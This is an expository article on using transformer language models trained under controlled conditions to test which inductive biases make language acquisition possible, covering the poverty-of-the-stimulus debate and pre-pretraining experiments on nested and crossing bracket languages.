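# Transformer language models as artificial learners: testing which inductive biases make human-like language acquisition possible

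## The learning problem and why researchers turn to artificial learners

Language acquisition is how children come to understand and speak the language of the people around them. By about the age of five, most children have the core of its grammar, although nobody has explained its rules to them and no two of them have heard the same sentences. Linguists and psychologists have argued since the 1960s over how much of this knowledge comes from the child and how much from what the child hears. One recent approach is to study artificial learners, which are language models that researchers train from scratch under controlled conditions to investigate learning. Most of these models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots.

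### Two rules for one set of questions

English speakers can turn the statement "The zebra does chuckle" into the yes/no question "Does the zebra chuckle?" by moving the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does", "has" or "can") to the front. *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt, 2023) uses this example to set out the problem. A learner who hears many such pairs could conclude that the rule is "move the first auxiliary", which is a linear rule because it depends only on word order. The learner could equally conclude that the rule is "move the auxiliary of the main clause", which is a hierarchical rule because applying it requires knowing how the words group into phrases and clauses.

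The two rules give the same question for any sentence with one auxiliary, so more sentences of that kind would not distinguish them. They give different questions for a sentence like "The man who has gone has seen the cat". The hierarchical rule yields "Has the man who has gone seen the cat?" The linear rule moves the first "has", which is inside the relative clause "who has gone", and yields "Has the man who gone has seen the cat?", which English speakers reject.

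One such sentence rules out "move the first auxiliary" but still fits "move the last auxiliary", and the learner needs another type of sentence to rule that out. However many sentences the learner has heard, some other rule will fit them all and differ on a sentence not yet heard. Finite data therefore never determine a generalisation by themselves, so something in the learner has to select among the rules that fit.

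### What an inductive bias is

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner that generalises has one, so researchers agree that children have inductive biases but disagree about which ones. The debate is confused because people conflate three separate questions about a bias.

One issue is whether the bias is innate or learned. A child who has already worked out that verb agreement depends on phrases may expect questions to depend on phrases too. That expectation would be a real bias in learning questions, even though the child acquired it from experience. Models can acquire biases this way too. Warstadt reports that the models' preference for linguistic over superficial generalisations grew smoothly with the amount of text they had already processed.

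A bias can also be specific to language or general. A preference for short descriptions is general, because it would favour compact theories of the weather as much as compact grammars. Whether a bias is specific to language is a separate question from whether it is innate. A limited memory span, for example, is presumably innate but not specific to language.

An inductive bias can be a hard limit or a soft preference. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that a grammar can move an auxiliary around a noun phrase of any length, but that no grammatical operation can insert a symbol in the middle of a string of even length. This is a hard limit, so no amount of evidence would get a child to learn such a rule. If the bias against a rule were only a soft preference, a learner could still acquire the rule with enough evidence, but would learn it more slowly or need more examples.

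When someone says that children have "a hierarchical bias", all of these options are still open.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The best-known argument in the field concludes that children's biases are innate and specific to language. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, lay it out in steps. Applied to yes/no questions it goes roughly like this:

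1. Children reliably arrive at the hierarchical rule.
2. What they hear is compatible with the hierarchical rule and with rivals to it. Sentences that would decide between the rules are very rare, and adults do not reliably correct the relevant mistakes.
3. A learner with only general-purpose biases could not reliably pick out the hierarchical rule from such input.
4. Therefore children bring to the task a bias specific to language.

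The evidence for premise 1 is decent. In a 1987 experiment, the psycholinguists Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted young children to produce questions that distinguish the structural rule from the linear one. Warstadt summarises the result by saying that children never consider the linear rule. Yang and colleagues more cautiously say that children apply the structural rule consistently from about four years and seven months of age.

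Premise 2 concerns direct positive evidence, meaning sentences in the input that contain the construction at issue. The linguists Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang put these at under 0.1 per cent of the sentences that adults address to children; Yang and colleagues counted 0.22 per cent in their own study. If a child heard five million sentences, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still include several thousand with the construction. Whether that is too few depends on how many a learner needs, which we can't determine from a corpus count.

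The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which has the least support. Yang and colleagues say only that it is "not obvious" how a general-purpose procedure would succeed, which is too weak to support a "must" in the conclusion. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, say the argument is weakened by the difficulty of judging what the evidence warrants. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, writes that intuitions about learnability may be unreliable, because it is hard to foresee which parts of a language might help a learner acquire another part. However, researchers can test premise 3 by building a learner without the supposed bias and seeing what it does.

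### What the two sides hold

Nativists accept the conclusion. In 1965, Chomsky cited not only the rarity of some sentences but also the poor quality of what children hear, the uniformity of the grammars they acquire, and how little those grammars vary with intelligence or motivation. He thought all of this left little hope that a learner with no prior information about the general character of language could learn a language.

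Proposals about what is innate have changed over the years. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, separated a broad language faculty, which includes the systems for perception, movement and concepts, from a narrow one. They hypothesized that the narrow faculty contains only recursion, the capacity to build an unlimited range of expressions from a finite stock of elements by placing phrases inside phrases, and that recursion is the only part of the language faculty unique to humans. They also suggested that it may have evolved for something other than language, such as number or navigation. Critics replied that much of grammar, such as sound patterns, case and agreement, is not recursive. Fitch, Hauser and Chomsky answered that their hypothesis was a testable proposal about a core component, and denied having made a blanket statement about language as an adaptation.

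The recursion hypothesis and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument are distinct, though easy to confuse. A learner could fully master recursion and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. If recursion came from navigation, it would be innate but not originally specific to language.

Usage-based theories, by contrast, hold that general-purpose memory and cognition are enough to learn a language. Children store what they hear, notice what recurs, and abstract patterns step by step. *Recurrent babbling* (2020) associates this view with Michael Tomasello and Adele Goldberg, among others. Researchers on statistical learning emphasise how much a child can extract from the distribution of sounds and words, and some add that children also infer what speakers intend. All of them accept that children bring biases to learning, but they think these biases are general and the input is richer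 than nativists allow.

Their best reply on yes/no questions relies on indirect evidence. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier argued in 2011 that even a child who never hears the decisive question hears thousands of other sentences that are easier to describe with phrases than without them. A learner looking for the simplest account of the whole language would therefore adopt phrase structure for general reasons, and the hierarchical question rule would follow. The argument is coherent, but it is again an empirical question whether a real learner with a real amount of data would behave that way.

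### Nested and crossing dependencies

To experiment on biases towards structure, researchers need a precise way to describe how much structure a pattern has. They take it from formal language theory, which defines a language as a set of strings. In the 1950s, Chomsky ranked these sets by the kind of machine needed to recognise them.

The strings (), ()() and so on form a regular language. A device with a fixed amount of memory can check them because it only has to track whether a bracket is open.

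Brackets can also be nested to any depth and come in more than one type, as in ([]) or (([])[]). A fixed amount of memory is then not enough, and the device needs a stack, which stores open brackets so that the most recently opened is the first to close. The set of all such strings with k types of bracket is a context-free language called k-Dyck. Its dependencies are nested, meaning that two pairs of brackets can sit side by side or one inside the other, but cannot cross.

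In ([)] every bracket closes, but the round pair and the square pair overlap without either containing the other. This is a crossing dependency. The language k-Shuffle Dyck contains all strings of k bracket types in which every bracket closes and pairs of different types may cross. With two or more types it is beyond any context-free grammar, and belongs among the context-sensitive languages. (The label applies to the whole infinite set. A single string like ([)] has no level of its own.)

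Human languages have both nested and crossing links. In "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", the links are nested. From the inside out, "dog" goes with "chased", "cat" with "bit", and "rat" with "died". Links cross in Swiss German subordinate clauses such as "mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche", word for word "we Hans the house helped paint", meaning "we helped Hans paint the house". The first verb, "hälfed", governs the dative "em Hans", and the second, "aastriiche", governs the accusative "es huus". Stuart Shieber used this construction in 1985 to prove that Swiss German is not context-free, assuming that grammar sets no upper limit on the number of such pairs. Nesting is much more common across languages, which raises the question of whether learners need a bias towards it.

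### How much children hear

Estimates of children's input vary a great deal. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, cite the home recordings of Betty Hart and Todd Risley, which give 3 to 11 million words a year, and later work by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, which gives about 2 to 7 million. Over five years that makes 15 to 55 million and 10 to 35 million. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, extrapolates from monthly rates and gets a wider range. His figures show how far ordinary language models are from any of this:

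| Learner | Language input |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million words |
| Five-year-old, high estimate | 60 million words |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | about 400 million words |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion tokens |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion tokens |

GPT-3's training text was about 8,000 times the high estimate for a five-year-old and 80,000 times the low one. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, so the units do not match exactly, but the mismatch is tiny compared with these gaps. Children near the low estimate also acquire language, so a model trained on 100 million words already receives more than some children need.

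Children learn language from far less data than large models do, which limits what the models' success can tell us about children. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that these models show a statistical learner can induce syntactic rules without innate grammar, but that this does not contradict the claim that children need innate grammar to learn from so much less data. Ordinary models do badly when trained on less data. In an interview reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), Frank said that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator".

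Newer work makes that look less inevitable, at least for words. A Princeton team under Uri Hasson trained one model for each of eight children, using only audio of what that child had heard in its first thousand days. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) reported in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, an article for a Russian science magazine, that the models built up a vocabulary of several thousand words at nearly the pace of real children. Models that did not review each day's recordings at the end of the day struggled to learn words. The reported results concern sounds and vocabulary, though, and the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about grammar.

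### What a transformer does, and how to test it

A transformer language model has one task, next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that could follow the tokens so far. Its central mechanism is attention. For each position in the text, the network computes a weight for every earlier position and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The weights depend on what the tokens are, so when the network processes a verb, it can use information from the subject ten words back as directly as from the previous word. Phrases and clauses are not built into the architecture, so if the model treats a relative clause as a unit, it learned to do so in training.

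Training starts from random weights, the numerical settings of the network, and adjusts them slightly after each batch of text to reduce the loss. The loss is the average of −ln P(token | preceding tokens) over all tokens, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. Random weights hold no knowledge of any language, but the model still has biases, because its architecture and training procedure favour some generalisations over others in ways that nobody fully understands.

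Researchers usually report the loss as its exponential, called perplexity, where lower is better. If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1/20, its loss would be ln 20, about 3.0, and its perplexity would be 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely tokens each time. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide the same text into the same tokens. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can fall when a model gets much better at predicting common words but learns nothing about a rare construction.

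Researchers test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect and only one of which is grammatical, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives its successive tokens, and the model passes if the grammatical sentence is more probable. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The standard collection is BLiMP, which has 67 types of contrast in twelve categories and a thousand pairs of each type. Warstadt and Bowman report that a transformer trained on about 30 billion words came within two percentage points of human accuracy in six of the twelve categories. Models trained on 100 million words did so in two at most, and models trained on 10 million in one.

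### Why not experiment on children

The direct way to find out what a child needs to learn language would be to take things away. Rulers are said to have tried this. Warstadt and Bowman recall that the emperor Frederick II had infants raised without hearing any language, to find out which one they would speak. No one is allowed to do this now, and milder versions are hardly more practical, since no researcher could keep a child from hearing one type of question for five years. Researchers also can't remove a predisposition from a child to see whether grammar still develops.

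Psychologists teach invented languages to volunteers. But *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) points out that these languages often have vocabularies of fewer than fifty items, and that it is unclear whether learning one engages the same mechanisms as learning a first language. The volunteers also often know a language already.

Researchers can control every sentence a model is trained on. They can delete all the decisive questions from a corpus, train one model on the result and another on the full text, and compare the two, then repeat the experiment with different random starting weights. It is hard to determine how far the results apply to people. Researchers have less exact control over the model's biases. They can change the architecture or what the model learns first, but Warstadt calls measuring and manipulating inductive bias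 a serious problem without great solutions so far.

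## Giving a model a bias by first training it on an artificial language

Researchers can change a model's bias by first training it on an artificial language, a phase called pre-pretraining or structural injection. For example, a network trained on a billion tokens of matched brackets starts learning English with weights already adapted to matching brackets. If it then learns English better than a network first trained on random sequences, the difference must come from the first phase. Researchers can vary the artificial language to change the bias while keeping the network and the English text the same.

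### Music, code and brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) introduced the design in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, using LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. They trained each LSTM on one kind of data, then froze everything except its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. They then trained embeddings for Spanish words and scored the network by its perplexity on Spanish. Embeddings can hold facts about single words, such as whether a word is a noun, but the frozen part connects words to each other. Any ability to connect words must therefore have come from the first phase of training.

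| First phase | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Flat pairs | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

The music came from 172 hours of piano performances, written out in a vocabulary of 310 symbols that have nothing in common with Spanish words. Even so, it nearly halved the perplexity that random words gave. (The idea is still alive: *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) puts music before language in the training of transformers.)

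Music and code both contain a lot of nesting, so Papadimitriou and Jurafsky tested whether nesting explained the gain. They used numbers as brackets: a number opened a pair at its first appearance and closed it at its second. In one corpus, the pairs nested. In the other, the flat corpus, they drew the distance between the two copies of each number from the distances between related words in Spanish. They placed each pair without regard to the others, so pairs often crossed. Although the flat corpus was only random numbers, each written twice, it lowered perplexity from 493 to 170, as low as the nested corpus did. Recursion was therefore sufficient for the gain in these networks, but not necessary.

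In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) moved to transformers and a different test. They trained a small version of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in masked words, on 100 million artificial tokens, and then trained the whole network on six English comprehension tasks. Training first on nested pairs raised the average score by 12.0 points over a network trained only on the English tasks, and training first on flat pairs raised it by 14.5. Starting with Kannada, a language of south-western India, raised it by 14.7, and starting with English by 20.5. The gain from flat pairs grew with the maximum distance allowed between the paired tokens, from 7.2 points at two places apart to 10.7 at four and 13.5 at six.

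Some of that gain probably has little to do with grammar. In one task, the network judges whether a sentence answers a question. When Chiang and Lee repeated the question in place of an answer, the network trained on nested pairs was right 1 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the one trained on English. It apparently relied on shared words to identify a good answer. The Kannada network did little better, at 9 per cent, so the shortcut isn't unique to training on nested pairs, but a network trained to find the second copy of a number ought to be especially good at it.

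Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, objected to writing both ends of a pair with the same token, because related words in a sentence usually differ, as "I" and "am" do. They gave each pair a distinct opening and closing token, froze the transformer after the first phase as in the 2020 design, and measured perplexity on English. Nested pairs gave lower perplexity than flat pairs, 160.6 against 175.7. When they used identical tokens, the order was reversed, with nested pairs averaging 212.4 and flat pairs 191.9.

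Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nesting. Ri and Tsuruoka made their flat sentences by shuffling the brackets at random, which tends to put the two ends of a pair further apart than their nesting procedure does. The flat and nested languages therefore differed in link length as well as in crossing, and Chiang and Lee had found that link length has its own effect.

### The 2023 procedure

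Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, returned to the question with transformers and controlled for link length. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take GPT-2-small, a transformer with 12 layers and about 124 million weights, and set all the weights at random.
2. Train it to predict the next token in an artificial corpus of 1 billion tokens for 5,000 steps. Each step covers 512 sequences of 512 tokens, so the network goes through the corpus about 1.3 times.
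3. Swap the embeddings of the 500 artificial tokens for a new set that covers the vocabulary of a human language.
4. Train the network on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque, three languages with very different grammars.
5. Measure its perplexity on Wikipedia text that it has not been trained on.

In step 4 the whole network keeps learning, whereas in 2020 only the embeddings did, so the bias from step 2 is a soft preference that enough Wikipedia text could overwrite. In an earlier version of the work, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's *Pretrain on just structure* (2023), the English phase covered only about 65 million tokens, which is in the range of what a child hears. The bracket phase is many times longer, so the design is useful for comparing biases but not as a method for learning from less data.

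The artificial tokens don't correspond to GPT-2's 50,257 English tokens, so every English token needs a new embedding in step 3. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky give each English token a copy of an old embedding picked at random, rather than random numbers, which may fall outside the range of embeddings that the network's first layer has learned to work with. Each old embedding gets about a hundred copies, so "the" and "glacier" may start out identical, and the network has to learn to tell them apart.

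In Chiang and Lee's earlier experiments, random embeddings wiped out the entire benefit of the first phase. The 2023 work relies for this step on *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022), whose evidence against random embeddings is more qualified. Wu and colleagues took models already trained on English and either shuffled their embeddings among the words or replaced them with random ones. Shuffling did less damage when the models went straight on to comprehension tasks, but the difference disappeared once the models had first trained on another 15 million tokens of text. Since the models in the 2023 work still have 65 million tokens of English to train on, the choice in step 3 may matter less than it seems.

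Losing the link between words and embeddings hurts performance in any case, and the researchers included a control to measure how much. They took an ordinary GPT-2 that had already learned English, resampled its embeddings in the same way, and trained it on the same text. This network had English structure in its upper layers and had lost only its words. Its perplexity is roughly the best score that first training on an artificial language could achieve in this set-up.

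The control doesn't show how a network with no first phase performs. Torstensson and Holmström (2025), in *A Grammar-Based Method for Instilling Empirical Dependency Structure in LLMs*, added that comparison and found that the network without a first phase did better than one first trained on brackets. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers six European languages, also reports that the first phase doesn't always help.

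### Four artificial languages

Each network in step 2 learns one of four languages. In the two bracket languages below, a capital letter opens a pair and its lowercase form closes it.

| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Draw every token at random | K T A A M B |
| REP | Draw ten tokens at random, repeat them in the same order, then draw ten new ones | K T A K T A (with blocks of three) |
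| NEST | Always close the most recently opened pair | A B b a |
| CROSS | Close every pair, in any order | A B a b |

RAND has no structure beyond the frequency of its tokens. REP has very little, since each token in a repeated block repeats the token ten places earlier. REP is a regular language because there are only finitely many possible blocks of ten. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky added it to find out whether NEST and CROSS have any effect that a trivial link between tokens would not.

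NEST is the language k-Dyck with 250 types of bracket. Anyone can generate a string of it by flipping a coin. Heads opens a new pair, and tails closes whichever pair opened last. Three heads, three tails, two heads and two tails might give:

A B C c b a D E e d

When the first tails comes up, three pairs are open, but only C can close. To predict the next closing bracket, a network needs to know only which of the open pairs was opened last.

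CROSS allows the same strings as k-Shuffle Dyck. The string above becomes a typical CROSS string if the pairs keep their lengths but move to new places:

A C c B D a b d E e

A and a are still five places apart, B and b are three apart, D and d are three apart, and the other two pairs are still neighbours. But the A, B and D links now all cross one another. After the D, three pairs are open and the rule allows any of them to close next, so the network has to track all three and how long each has been open.

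The program counts how often each link length occurs in NEST and draws the lengths for CROSS from the same distribution, rather than rearranging NEST strings one at a time. It moves a bracket slightly when another token already occupies its place. If the link lengths weren't matched, CROSS could have outperformed NEST simply because it gave the network more practice with long links.

Matching the lengths also makes NEST and CROSS more alike than their names suggest. According to Torstensson and Holmström, a new pair of nested brackets opens with probability 0.49. If opening were more likely than closing, the number of open brackets would keep growing. A newly opened pair therefore closes at the next step slightly more than half the time. About half of all links in both languages join neighbouring tokens, and a link between neighbours can't cross another link.

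### Crossing links did better than nested ones

In all three human languages, networks trained first on CROSS reached the lowest perplexity, followed by NEST, REP and RAND. The earlier version of the experiment, which used only English and a first phase of 10,000 steps, gave the same order.

REP beat RAND, so even copying prepares a model better than noise does. But both bracket languages did far better than REP, so predictable links between tokens aren't enough to explain the bracket languages' advantage.

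RAND is a weak baseline because a language could beat it just by doing less harm. Ri and Tsuruoka found that training a network on random tokens first could leave it worse off than no training at all, especially if it was an LSTM. When earlier tokens are useless for predicting the next one, a network learns to discard them. They confirmed this by trying to recover nearby tokens from the networks' internal states, which worked less well after training on random tokens than with untrained weights.

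The error bars are weaker evidence about the gap between CROSS and NEST than they appear to be. They come from five runs of the Wikipedia phase with different random seeds, all starting from an artificial phase that is already complete. They show that step 4 is stable, but not whether a second network, trained on CROSS from different random weights, would turn out equally good. The agreement across English, Japanese and Basque doesn't settle this either if all three start from the same trained networks, since one unusually good CROSS network would improve the results in all three languages. Ri and Tsuruoka were more careful. They trained three networks on each artificial language, then trained each network on English three times.

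In a second experiment, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky mixed the two kinds of link by generating NEST strings in which a small share of the pairs did not have to nest. In "A B X b a x", for instance, A and B nest as usual, while X closes three places after it opened, regardless of what else is open. Compared with pure NEST, including 1 per cent of such pairs lowered perplexity by about 5 points on average, and including 10 per cent lowered it by about 9.

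A sequence of 512 tokens has room for 256 pairs, so 1 per cent means two or three crossing pairs in each sequence. Yet these alone gave more than half of the gain from the 10 per cent mixture. Torstensson and Holmström also report that pure CROSS was only slightly better than the 10 per cent mixture. Most of the advantage of CROSS seems to come from having some crossing links at all, and a learner could have that advantage while keeping a strong bias towards nesting. Such a learner would suit human languages, where nesting is common and crossing is rare.

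### A skewed vocabulary

The third experiment concerned how often each token occurs. In human languages, a few words are very common and most are rare. This pattern roughly follows Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to 1/(r + 2.7). In a vocabulary of 500 tokens that follows this law, the most common token is about 136 times as frequent as the rarest.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained networks on artificial languages with Zipfian frequencies and on versions in which all tokens were equally common. In *Pretrain on just structure*, the Zipfian version led to lower perplexity on English for all four languages. This is strange because step 3 destroys all information about which tokens were common, so the word "the" inherits the embedding of a frequent token only by chance. The network must have stored something about uneven frequencies elsewhere in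 its weights, but nobody knows exactly what. A similar but much smaller effect had appeared in 2020, when random words with Spanish frequencies gave a perplexity of 493 and equally common ones gave 514.

The benefit of Zipfian frequencies doesn't simply add to the benefit of brackets. The researchers got mixed results when they combined Zipfian frequencies with structure in the later work, and Papadimitriou says only, in the lecture slides *Structural Transfer Learning*, that the vocabulary effect "does not necessarily combine with structure". Some evidence suggests that people prefer Zipfian frequencies too.

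### What follows for the recursion hypothesis

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch took recursion to be the uniquely human part of the language faculty. If recursion is also the bias that makes language learnable, few other artificial languages should prepare a model better than NEST. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky conclude that recursion is a strong bias for learning language, but that other complex ways of linking tokens may work as well or better. They present this as an alternative to the view that recursion is necessary.

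They write that their experiments cannot prove what biases the human language system has, because the networks come from an opaque optimisation process and needn't learn as people do. In a later talk, *What can language models teach us about structure in human language?*, Papadimitriou calls language models "hypothesis generators". Here the hypothesis is that a readiness to track crossing links might be one of the things that help people start learning language.

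That seems fair, although the evidence against a special role for recursion is weaker than the ranking suggests. CROSS doesn't require pairs to nest, but a network trained on it still sees many nested pairs. In the ten-letter CROSS string above, the pair C c sits inside the pair A a, and such nesting is very common in longer strings. The experiment shows that requiring all pairs to nest doesn't help a network learn from Wikipedia, and may hinder it.

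The ranking may also reflect what a transformer learns easily from Wikipedia. If it learns nesting quickly from English text but is slow to learn to keep track of many open links, a first phase on CROSS would help more than one on NEST, even if nesting mattered more to English grammar. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), which repeats the first phase with k-Shuffle Dyck, looks for an explanation in both what transformers can compute and the structure of language.

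A 9-point drop in perplexity could come from better grammar or from better guesses about which names and topics will recur, and perplexity is too coarse a measure to distinguish the two. To detect a bias directly, a researcher would need test sentences for which the competing generalisations lead to different predictions. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky point out that crossing links are typical of some syntax but also of reference and discourse, for example between a pronoun and the person it stands for. Tracking such links would help a network predict encyclopedia articles, which keep returning to the same people and places over long stretches. It might help much less with the short sentences that adults say to small children.

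## Which artificial structures help, and by what mechanism

Training on crossing brackets may have prepared networks for human language better than training on nested ones simply because transformers learn crossing brackets more easily. The Chomsky hierarchy can't settle this, because it ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them, and transformers don't work like those machines. Researchers have therefore developed a separate ranking of languages for transformers.

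### What transformers can compute and what they learn

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved an upper bound on what transformers can compute. They showed that a simple logic called FO(M), first-order logic with majority, can express anything a transformer can compute, assuming that the transformer's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. A statement in FO(M) can assert that some position in a string has a property, that every position has it, or that at least half of them do. For example, a string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's if at least half its positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. No transformer covered by the proof can compute a pattern outside FO(M), and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that transformers can't compute many of the patterns inside it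 either.

In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) defined C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count tokens, add and subtract the counts, and compare them. They proved that for every C-RASP program, some transformer recognises the same language, which gives a lower bound on what transformers can recognise. Attention is well suited to counting because a position that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens receives an average, from which the network can get the share of those tokens that were, say, opening brackets. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that idealised transformers that calculate with fixed precision recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs recognise.

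A transformer may be able to represent a pattern but fail to learn it from examples. C-RASP is also a good guide to which patterns transformers learn. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 17 regular languages, using strings of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of the languages in a version of C-RASP that can also refer to neighbouring positions, and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised to the longer strings in the 13 languages with programs and failed in the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same pattern for regular languages. However, according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no general method can calculate how long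 the training strings must be before a network generalises.

### Counting brackets and remembering their order

A program needs one counter to check a string of 1-Dyck, which has a single type of bracket. The counter tracks how many brackets are still open. For (()()), it runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The string is valid because the counter never falls below zero and ends at zero. Yang and Chiang's program for 1-Dyck uses this method.

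In k-Shuffle Dyck, each type of bracket needs its own counter, but the types don't interact. For the string ([)] the two counters run as follows:

| Token read | ( | [ | ) | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round brackets open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square brackets open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither counter falls below zero and both end at zero, so the string is valid in 2-Shuffle Dyck. It is invalid in 2-Dyck, but the counters can't detect the error because both are at one after ([ and also after [(. In 2-Dyck, only a square bracket can close next after ([, and only a round one after [(, so the learner has to know which unclosed bracket was opened last.

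Counters miss more differences in bracket order as strings grow. Twenty opening brackets of two types can come in 2^20 orders, about a million, and each order needs a different sequence of closing brackets. Two counters can distinguish only 21 cases, from no round brackets to twenty. Huang and colleagues proved that the information a C-RASP program carries from the first half of a string to the second grows only with the logarithm of the length. Recognising 2-Dyck requires that information to grow in proportion to the length, so no C-RASP program recognises k-Dyck with two or more types. An FO(M) formula can, because it can compare two positions at once, which lets it find the opening bracket that belongs to each closing one and check that their types match.

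For a transformer, context-sensitive k-Shuffle Dyck is easier than context-free k-Dyck. Some regular languages are harder than either. The best known is parity, the set of binary strings with an even number of ones. A two-state machine can recognize it, but transformers struggle to learn it and no C-RASP program computes it.

### The preference for insensitive functions

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the trouble with parity to its sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a yes/no function f, for strings x of n ones and zeros, is

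as(f) = (1/2^n) × Σ over all x of (the number of single symbols in x whose change would flip f(x)).

For parity this is n, because changing any symbol flips the answer. For the question "are most symbols ones?" it is roughly √n, and for "is the first symbol a one?" it is 1.

Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long strings, a tiny random change to its weights ruins its answers. Training moves the weights in small steps and tends to settle where small changes do little harm, so it rarely finds weights that compute such a function.

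They also observed the preference directly by training transformers on random yes/no functions of ten-symbol strings. Each transformer was trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and then predicted the answers for the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when there were few training examples. This inductive bias comes from the architecture and is not specific to language. The proofs cover very long inputs and networks that read the whole string at once, so they may not fully apply to models that read from left to right.

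### The expressivity hypothesis

Michael Hu and colleagues combined the two rankings in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Their expressivity hypothesis holds that an artificial language gives a transformer a helpful bias if it is hierarchically structured and definable in C-RASP. They chose four languages to test it:

| | Context-free | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Definable in C-RASP | 1-Dyck | k-Shuffle Dyck |
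| Definable only in FO(M) | k-Dyck | Copy language |

A string in the copy language is any sequence followed by an exact repetition of itself, such as 123123. All its links cross.

The researchers first trained Pythia-160M, a transformer with 160 million weights, on one of these languages for 500 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 260 million tokens. The k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck languages had 64 types of bracket. The researchers then trained the same network for 10,000 steps on C4, a collection of English web pages. For comparison, they also trained networks with no first phase, networks whose first phase used random strings, and networks whose first phase was 500 steps on other C4 text. The table shows the results for each language at the first-phase length that worked best.

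| First phase | Loss on English | BLiMP score (%) | English steps saved per step of the first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 | – |
| Random ones and zeros | 3.810 | 71.2 | −6.60 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2 | −5.97 |
| Copy language | 3.792 | 71.4 | −0.25 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7 | 3.01 |
| English (C4) | 3.754 | 71.0 | 6.65 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.57 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8 | 7.15 |

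A first phase of training on random strings did harm, so whether a first phase helps depends on its content. The copy language didn't help at any dose. All three bracket languages helped, and k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss by 0.039, a drop of about 4 per cent in perplexity. As the dose of a bracket language increased, the loss on English first fell and then rose, and too much did harm. The best dose of k-Shuffle Dyck was 500 steps, the smallest tried, while k-Dyck did best at about 1,000.

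Crossing and nested brackets give almost the same results here. The losses differ by 0.002, with margins of error around 0.015. The value in the last column is about twice as high for k-Shuffle Dyck only because k-Dyck was trained for twice as many steps. Multiplying each value by the number of steps gives nearly equal totals, with about 3,575 English steps saved for k-Shuffle Dyck and 3,570 for k-Dyck.

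By the same arithmetic, the 500 steps of additional English in the control saved more than 3,300 steps of English. One step of English is very unlikely to replace six others, so part of the saving probably comes from training in two phases, for instance from restarting the learning-rate schedule. Two-phase training can't be the whole explanation, because the random strings came with the same restart and did harm. But it means that the size of the saving isn't a clean measure of what models learn from brackets.

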